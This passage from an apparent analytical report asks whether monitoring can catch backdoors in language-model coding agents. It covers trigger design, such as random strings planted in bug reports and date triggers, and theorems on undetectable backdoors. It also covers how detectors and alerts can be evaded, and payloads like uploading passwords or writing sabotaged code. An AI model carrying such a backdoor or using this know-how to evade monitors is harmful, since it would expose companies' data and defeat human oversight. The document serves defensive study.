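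An 80 percent chance of distinguishing 59 percent from 70 percent at the 5 percent significance level requires a sample of about 300 programs per client. Testing whether the combination has an effect beyond those of its two parts requires about 600 per client, or 2,400 in all. Those numbers are modest for a model that anyone can run, and the researchers should spread the programs over several tasks chosen before they see any results.

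Swapping words in the prompt can also separate a word's political meaning from its accidental features. A Hong Kong hiking club shares the pro-democracy group's location but not its politics, and an invented organisation has no history in the training data. To test the upload, the researchers could ask for a detection rule unrelated to `curl`. If the uploads stop, the wording of the task probably prompted them.

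None of these swaps can prove intent, because an attacker who wanted to harm all critics of the Chinese government would produce much the same broad pattern as spillover from censorship.

### Access to the training data

Of these sources, only the training data can give direct evidence of whether someone intended the behavior. Alibaba could search its records for the bucket's name, the test string and the proxy's address template. If it found thousands of routine sandbox sessions that store files in such buckets, they would explain the upload as a habit left over from training. A set of examples pairing harmless security tasks with uploads would be much harder to explain innocently, and the record of who added them would matter as much as the examples themselves.

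A search of the training data that found nothing suspicious would be weaker evidence than one that found something, because someone could have edited the weights directly or hidden the behaviour in data that looks harmless, like the lists of numbers that led a model to answer in German.

Outsiders can still test whether ordinary training could produce these behaviours. They could take an open model with no known political training, fine-tune it on censored answers that contain no code, and then give it Hirundo's task. If it begins to write worse code for the Hong Kong group, censorship training alone can cause the gap. To test the upload, they could train a model on ordinary agent sessions that use a company's storage buckets, then count how often it uploads something during unrelated tasks. A positive result would not prove that Qwen has no hidden purpose, but it would remove the main reason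 to suspect one, which is that no ordinary cause seems able to produce the behaviour.

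## Does monitoring catch backdoors? The argument premise by premise

The case for relying on monitoring is that a backdoor has to change what the model does before it can cause harm, so a company that watches closely enough should notice. That argument has five premises:

1. The trigger appears in traffic the company monitors before the backdoor has done serious harm.
2. When the backdoor activates, it leaves a trace in something the company records.
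3. A detector can distinguish that trace from ordinary variation.
4. The alarms are few enough for people to examine.
5. The company responds in time.

Monitoring catches a backdoor only if all five premises hold for that backdoor. If each premise had a 90 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all five holding would be 59 percent. The real chance could be much lower, because an attacker can design a backdoor to break whichever premise is weakest.

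monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, divide up a similar assurance, that an AI company would notice if one of its own agents went rogue. Their six claims include that monitors cover every internal use of the model, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. Trust matters for backdoors too. If the hypothetical company used a second copy of version 2 to review version 2's work, the reviewer would read the same trigger and might have the same backdoor.

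### 1. The trigger appears before serious harm

A folder name that triggers the backdoor 100 times a week gives the company many chances to notice it, far more than a date would. Suppose version 2's backdoor depends on the year given in the prompt, as in the Sleeper Agents models, and activates when that year is 2028. On New Year's Day, the trigger would go from almost no prompts to almost all of them, setting off the backdoor in up to about 1,000 steps a minute. The harm would start as soon as the monitors had anything to detect.

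The company can deal with this trigger by testing future dates in advance, because there are few of them. Testing 20 routine tasks with each date in the next ten years takes about 73,000 runs, less than 1 percent of a normal week's steps. The tests must use the live system's date format and detect the payload.

A trigger that only the attacker knows is harder to catch. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that tells it how to alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants. Until it does, the bank's traffic contains no triggered applications, so random spot-checks will not find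 one.

The bank could probably survive the first few bad loans and might notice the pattern later. With a coding agent, there may be no time to notice a pattern, because the serious harm can happen the first time the trigger appears. An attacker could choose a random string of 20 letters, which will not occur in the company's traffic by accident, and put it in a public bug report that the agent is likely to read. The agent's first triggered step could be to upload a password that opens the company's main database.

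The attacker needs a way to get the trigger string to the agent. An agent that reads only the company's own files is therefore much safer from a secret trigger than one that reads web pages, but it is no safer when the trigger is a folder name that the company supplies itself.

### What silence proves

Suppose the company has inspected n requests and found no sign of a backdoor. If a share p of requests contained the trigger, and each request were independent, the chance of finding none would be

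(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This falls to 5 percent when pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the company can be 95 percent confident that the trigger rate is below about 3/n. For a year's traffic of 520 million steps, the limit is one in 173 million steps.

At that rate, the company should still expect about three triggered steps in the following year. Whatever n is, a clean record cannot rule out about three events in the next period of equal length. That is reassuring if each event adds one flaw to a program, but much less so if a single event can expose every customer's data.

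The calculation also assumes that the company would have recognised every triggered step. If its detector catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the company inspects only 1 percent of its traffic, n is the number of steps it inspected, so the limit is 100 times higher than if it had inspected all of them. If the detector cannot recognise the payload, the calculation provides no limit, however many steps the company checks.

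The limit also applies only to traffic like that already inspected. The 520 million steps from 2027 would contain almost no 2028 dates, so they could not rule out a backdoor that activates on every request in 2028. A new customer, programming language or folder name can also introduce inputs missing from the old records, which therefore can't be used to predict how the model will respond to them.

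### 2. The backdoor leaves a trace in the records

A backdoor can do harm only by changing the model's output, so a harmful one leaves at least an unusual command, a flawed line of code or a misleading answer, as well as a change in the activations. The company may not have recorded any of these, but if it hosts its own model, it can prevent most gaps in its records.

The model's written reasoning is a less dependable record. In Cohere's test, Qwen concluded in its reasoning that it would call no tools, then immediately attempted the upload. More generally, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

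### 3. A detector can recognise the trace

Weekly averages can't reveal a trigger this rare, because one step in 100,000 barely changes a measure such as the population stability index, so the detector has to judge individual steps. Several detectors have done this well on backdoors that researchers planted. Two mathematical results address whether any detector could do it for every backdoor, though the defender's task differs between them.

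Goldwasser and colleagues study a defender who examines a model for a backdoor. Their most general theorem covers a defender who can send inputs to the model but cannot see its weights. It assumes that digital signatures are secure, as much of the internet's security already does. Under this assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. This holds even if the defender can query both versions. Someone who has collected triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

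A stronger theorem covers a defender who has the weights and the training data. An attacker who uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the method's random numbers, can produce a backdoored model that no efficient test can distinguish from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and randomly initialised networks with one hidden layer, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve. They did not prove it for large language models.

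These theorems rule out a scanner that takes any model from any source and certifies that it has no backdoor. Searching a model's weights can still be useful. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its tests, and the theorems assume an attacker with far more control over the model than someone who poisons a web page has.

### Why live monitoring is a different problem

Live monitoring spares the defender from having to search for an input that triggers the backdoor, because the attacker supplies one when using it. A defender who examines the model before release has to find such an input among an enormous number of possible ones.

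Suppose the company has both the original model and the backdoored version. By the first theorem, it could search for centuries without finding an input on which they differ. But when the attacker sends a triggered request, the company can detect the backdoor by running both models on that request and comparing the answers. A company that downloaded the backdoored version will rarely have the original, so it needs another way to check requests.

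Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input. If the trigger is a small, precise change to the input, the noise may disrupt it. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes. Adding noise also suits a numerical loan application better than a coding request, where a random change to a file name may break the task.

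Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the live problem directly. Their paper, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a game with yes-or-no functions:

1. The attacker chooses a kind of input, such as loan applications, and an original function from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
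4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender has a full description of the function and can draw as many ordinary inputs as needed, but doesn't have the original to compare it with.

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the *VC dimension*, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing power, the best success rate a defender can guarantee is about

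1 − c·d·ε,

where c is a constant, or one half if that is higher. A defender can always get one half by guessing.

For example, suppose every function in the class approves loans below some limit and rejects the rest. This class has d = 1. To change the answer for one application, the attacker has to move the limit past it, which also changes the answer for every amount between the old limit and the new one. If the attacker may change only one answer in 100,000, the trigger has to be extremely close to the limit. The defender can therefore flag every application that near the limit. Very few ordinary applications will be that close, so the defender is nearly always right.

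In this setting, a rarer backdoor is easier to recognise, because a function that changes so few answers must be unusual for its class. With weekly averages, by contrast, a rarer trigger is harder to detect.

The guarantee is too weak to help with a large language model. A neural network's VC dimension, d, is typically at least of the same order as its number of weights. With 8 billion weights and ε at one in 100,000, d·ε is about 80,000, and the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing. This is the worst case, in which the attacker makes full use of the network's flexibility, and real attackers may use far less of it.

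### When computing time is limited

Real detectors also have limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues proved that for circuits of any reasonable size, no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker, even when the backdoor changes the answer on a single input. The proof assumes that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse, and that software can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Cryptographers widely believe the first assumption and have good evidence for the second.

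A neural network can carry out the same calculations as such a circuit, so no fast detector can work for every possible set of weights. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled function in their proof, and that it would take an attacker who edits the weights directly and knows a good deal of cryptography. They also note that a defender who had the secret key used to build this backdoor could easily detect it, which suggests that records of how a model was made can help even when inspecting the finished model reveals nothing.

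The encouraging theorem also depends on the trigger being chosen at random, but a real attacker would choose it deliberately. If the attacker could freely choose the trigger and both functions, the defender could not tell which function was the original, since two loan models that disagree about one application could each be a tampered copy of the other. The discouraging theorem still holds, because an attacker who can choose the trigger is at least as strong as one who has to accept a random one.

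Some classes of function do allow fast detection, such as *decision trees*, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until they reach an answer. A path of three questions covers one in eight random inputs, and a path of 20 covers about one in a million. An attacker who wants to change very few answers therefore has to put the change at the end of a long path. The detector counts the questions on the current input's path and raises an alarm if there are too many, without running the tree on any other input. This works when all inputs are equally likely and the tree is not too large.

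Counting the questions resembles checking a model's activations, because both look at how the answer came about. But Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which a similar check fails. It is a logical formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input. On random inputs, every part of the formula receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so a detector that checks the parts separately would find nothing unusual when the trigger arrives. An equivalent formula has a part that is almost never active, which would be easy to notice. Whether a model's activations look unusual can therefore depend on how it carries out a calculation, even when the inputs and outputs are identical.

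### Triggers that use the model's ordinary circuits

A February 2026 study by Lasnier and colleagues gives evidence of how a real language model carries out a backdoor. It examined the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two backdoors during the original training, whereas most experiments add a backdoor later, by fine-tuning. In the Gaperon models, a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German.

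The researchers wanted to know whether the switch uses separate parts of the model or the parts that normally determine the model's language. They looked at *attention heads*, the units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the heads involved in the backdoors, they again replaced activations from a fake Latin phrase with those from the real one, but one head at a time. They then looked for the heads involved in ordinary language choice by making the same kind of replacement between English and foreign-language passages, with no Latin phrase.

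Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases, depending on the model and language. Two random sets of ten would share less than one on average. The most important shared head also tended to produce similar output for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language, though the similarity was weak for French in the smallest model. Switching off the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they had seen so much French in training that they could rely on other heads.

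The position of these heads affects where a detector should be placed. The largest model detected the phrase within its first four to seven layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that responded to the trigger were mostly in the top third. Activations at a late layer might therefore resemble those of an ordinary French conversation, and the triggered request could look normal if the detector's baseline includes such conversations. Activations at an earlier layer might still show that the prompt contained something odd.

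Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors based on unusual activations may miss some backdoors. Their evidence is indirect because they did not run a detector. They also studied only two backdoors, both harmless and of the same kind. The payload was a switch of language, which the models already did well. A coding agent's payload could also reuse ordinary abilities, since downloading a script is a normal part of the agent's work, but it is not known whether harmful backdoors do this.

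Keenan and colleagues argue that functional attribution succeeds because hidden backdoors rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers, so the Gaperon backdoors would be a good test of the method.

### 4. The alarms are few enough to examine

Suppose the company has a detector that catches 99 percent of triggered steps and flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. In a week of ten million steps, 100 of them triggered, it raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Only about 1 percent of the alarms are real. The false positive rate has to fall to 0.001 percent before about half of them are:

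| False positive rate | True alarms a week | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% | 0.9945 |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% | 0.99495 |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 100 | 50% | 0.994995 |

This improvement barely changes the AUROC. For a detector with a single threshold, a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, the AUROC is (1 + t − f)/2. Reducing f from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent removes 99 percent of the false alarms but adds less than 0.0005 to the AUROC. Most papers round to two or three decimal places, so these detectors could look identical in a published comparison.

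Published thresholds are also often far too loose for this traffic. Keenan and colleagues, for example, mention that a company might set its threshold to give a 5 percent false positive rate on trusted data. At that rate, monitoring the coding agent would produce about 500,000 false alarms a week.

The 99 percent detection rate is also uncertain, because a company has to measure it on made-up attacks. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

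### Combining detectors

Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. Suppose each catches 99 percent of triggered steps and flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Both will flag about one harmless step in a million, or about ten a week, and about 98 of the 100 triggered steps. More than 90 percent of the joint alarms are then real, compared with 1 percent for either detector alone.

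The improvement depends heavily on the two detectors' false alarms being independent. If the second detector also flags one in ten of the harmless steps that the first flags, there are 1,000 joint false alarms instead of ten, and only 9 percent of the joint alarms are real. If both detectors always flag the same harmless steps, the second adds nothing.

Detectors that use the same activations are unlikely to be independent, as EleutherAI's experiments showed. Keenan and colleagues argue that functional attribution provides a separate signal, but they leave measuring its independence to future work. An activation score and a check for new network addresses are probably more independent, although an unfamiliar project could trigger both.

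The company can run two detectors on harmless traffic to measure how often they raise the same false alarms. But it needs examples of the backdoor to measure how often they miss the same triggered steps, and an attacker may have designed the backdoor to evade both detectors.

### How many alarms someone has to read

The company can discover that it has a backdoor without examining all 10,000 alarms. If 1 percent of them are real, a random sample of about 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, by the same calculation that gave the 3/n limit. Reviewing the sample at five minutes per alarm takes 25 hours. The reviewer still has to recognise the triggered step, which is much easier for an unexplained download than for a subtle flaw in a program. Sampling also does not stop the other 99 triggered steps.

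OpenAI's experience suggests that a monitor can review heavy traffic and still raise a manageable number of alarms. The news site AINews describes a GPT-5.4-based monitor that reviewed tens of millions of the company's internal coding-agent sessions. According to LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations led to moderate alerts that people had to review, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions.

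The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported. This is a useful check, but it covers only behaviour that people noticed. A backdoor that makes the model write plausible but flawed code might have escaped both the employees and the monitor, so the low number of alerts is better evidence about the reviewers' workload than about missed backdoors.

### 5. The response comes in time

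How quickly the company has to respond depends on the payload. OpenAI's monitor flagged misaligned behaviour within 30 minutes. The coding agent takes about 30,000 steps in that time. If the trigger is the folder name, it affects about one step in 100,000, so a 30-minute delay will usually allow at most one more triggered step. If the trigger is a date, it could affect nearly all 30,000 steps before anyone reads the first alert.

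Even a single step may be too many:

| Payload | When the harm occurs | What an alert after 30 minutes can do | What holding the step can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads a password | Within seconds | Lets the company change the password, perhaps before anyone uses it | Prevent the upload |
| Adds a login key | When the attacker logs in | Lets the company remove the key, often in time | Prevent the change |
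| Writes insecure code | When someone exploits the finished program | Lets the company repair the code before release | Keep the code out of the project |

An *alert* tells a person about a step that has already happened, while a *block* stops the step before it takes effect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes both uses, where a detection triggers either an automated safeguard or human review, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures. For a one-step upload, only a block can prevent the loss. An alert can still limit the damage from a stolen password, because the company can change it, but it cannot undo the theft of a customer database.

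A block needs a higher detection rate than an alert does. A detector that catches 99 percent of triggered steps will almost certainly reveal the backdoor by the end of the first week, but if it is used as a block, it still lets about one upload a week through until somebody investigates. If the company blocks a step when either of two detectors flags it, and their errors are independent, both would miss a triggered step only one time in 10,000, or about once in two years at this trigger rate. This would interrupt about 20,000 harmless steps a week, twice as many as with one detector. The company therefore has to combine the same detectors differently for alerts, requiring both to flag a step so that the alerts are easier to review.

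The company can reduce the interruptions by blocking only actions that could do immediate harm, such as those that use the internet. If one step in 50 uses the internet, that is 200,000 steps a week. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, one detector would hold up about 200 harmless steps a week, and a developer could approve each with a click. But many developers would soon approve them without looking, so the company may prefer to send the few most suspicious steps to someone else.

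A fixed list of permitted addresses can block an upload without any detector. It stops every connection to an unlisted address, whether the cause is a backdoor, a training fault or a developer's mistake, so nobody has to determine intent first. An upload to a permitted service would still get through.

Slow sabotage gives the company more time. Suppose the payload adds one flaw to a program on each triggered step, and new code takes two weeks to reach customers. If the company discovers the backdoor after four weeks, it has about 400 flaws to find, and roughly half have already reached customers. If it had discovered the backdoor within two weeks, it could have repaired every flaw before release. Alerts are fast enough to make that possible, provided the records show which steps wrote which code.

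Slow sabotage is hard to recognise. Weeks can pass before someone exploits a missing security check, but the omission looks like an ordinary mistake. An upload to an unknown server is easier to spot but takes effect at once. Faster alerts do little in either case. The company needs to block the upload or restrict the agent's permissions. To catch the flawed code, it needs a security review of everything the agent writes, including the steps that no detector flagged.
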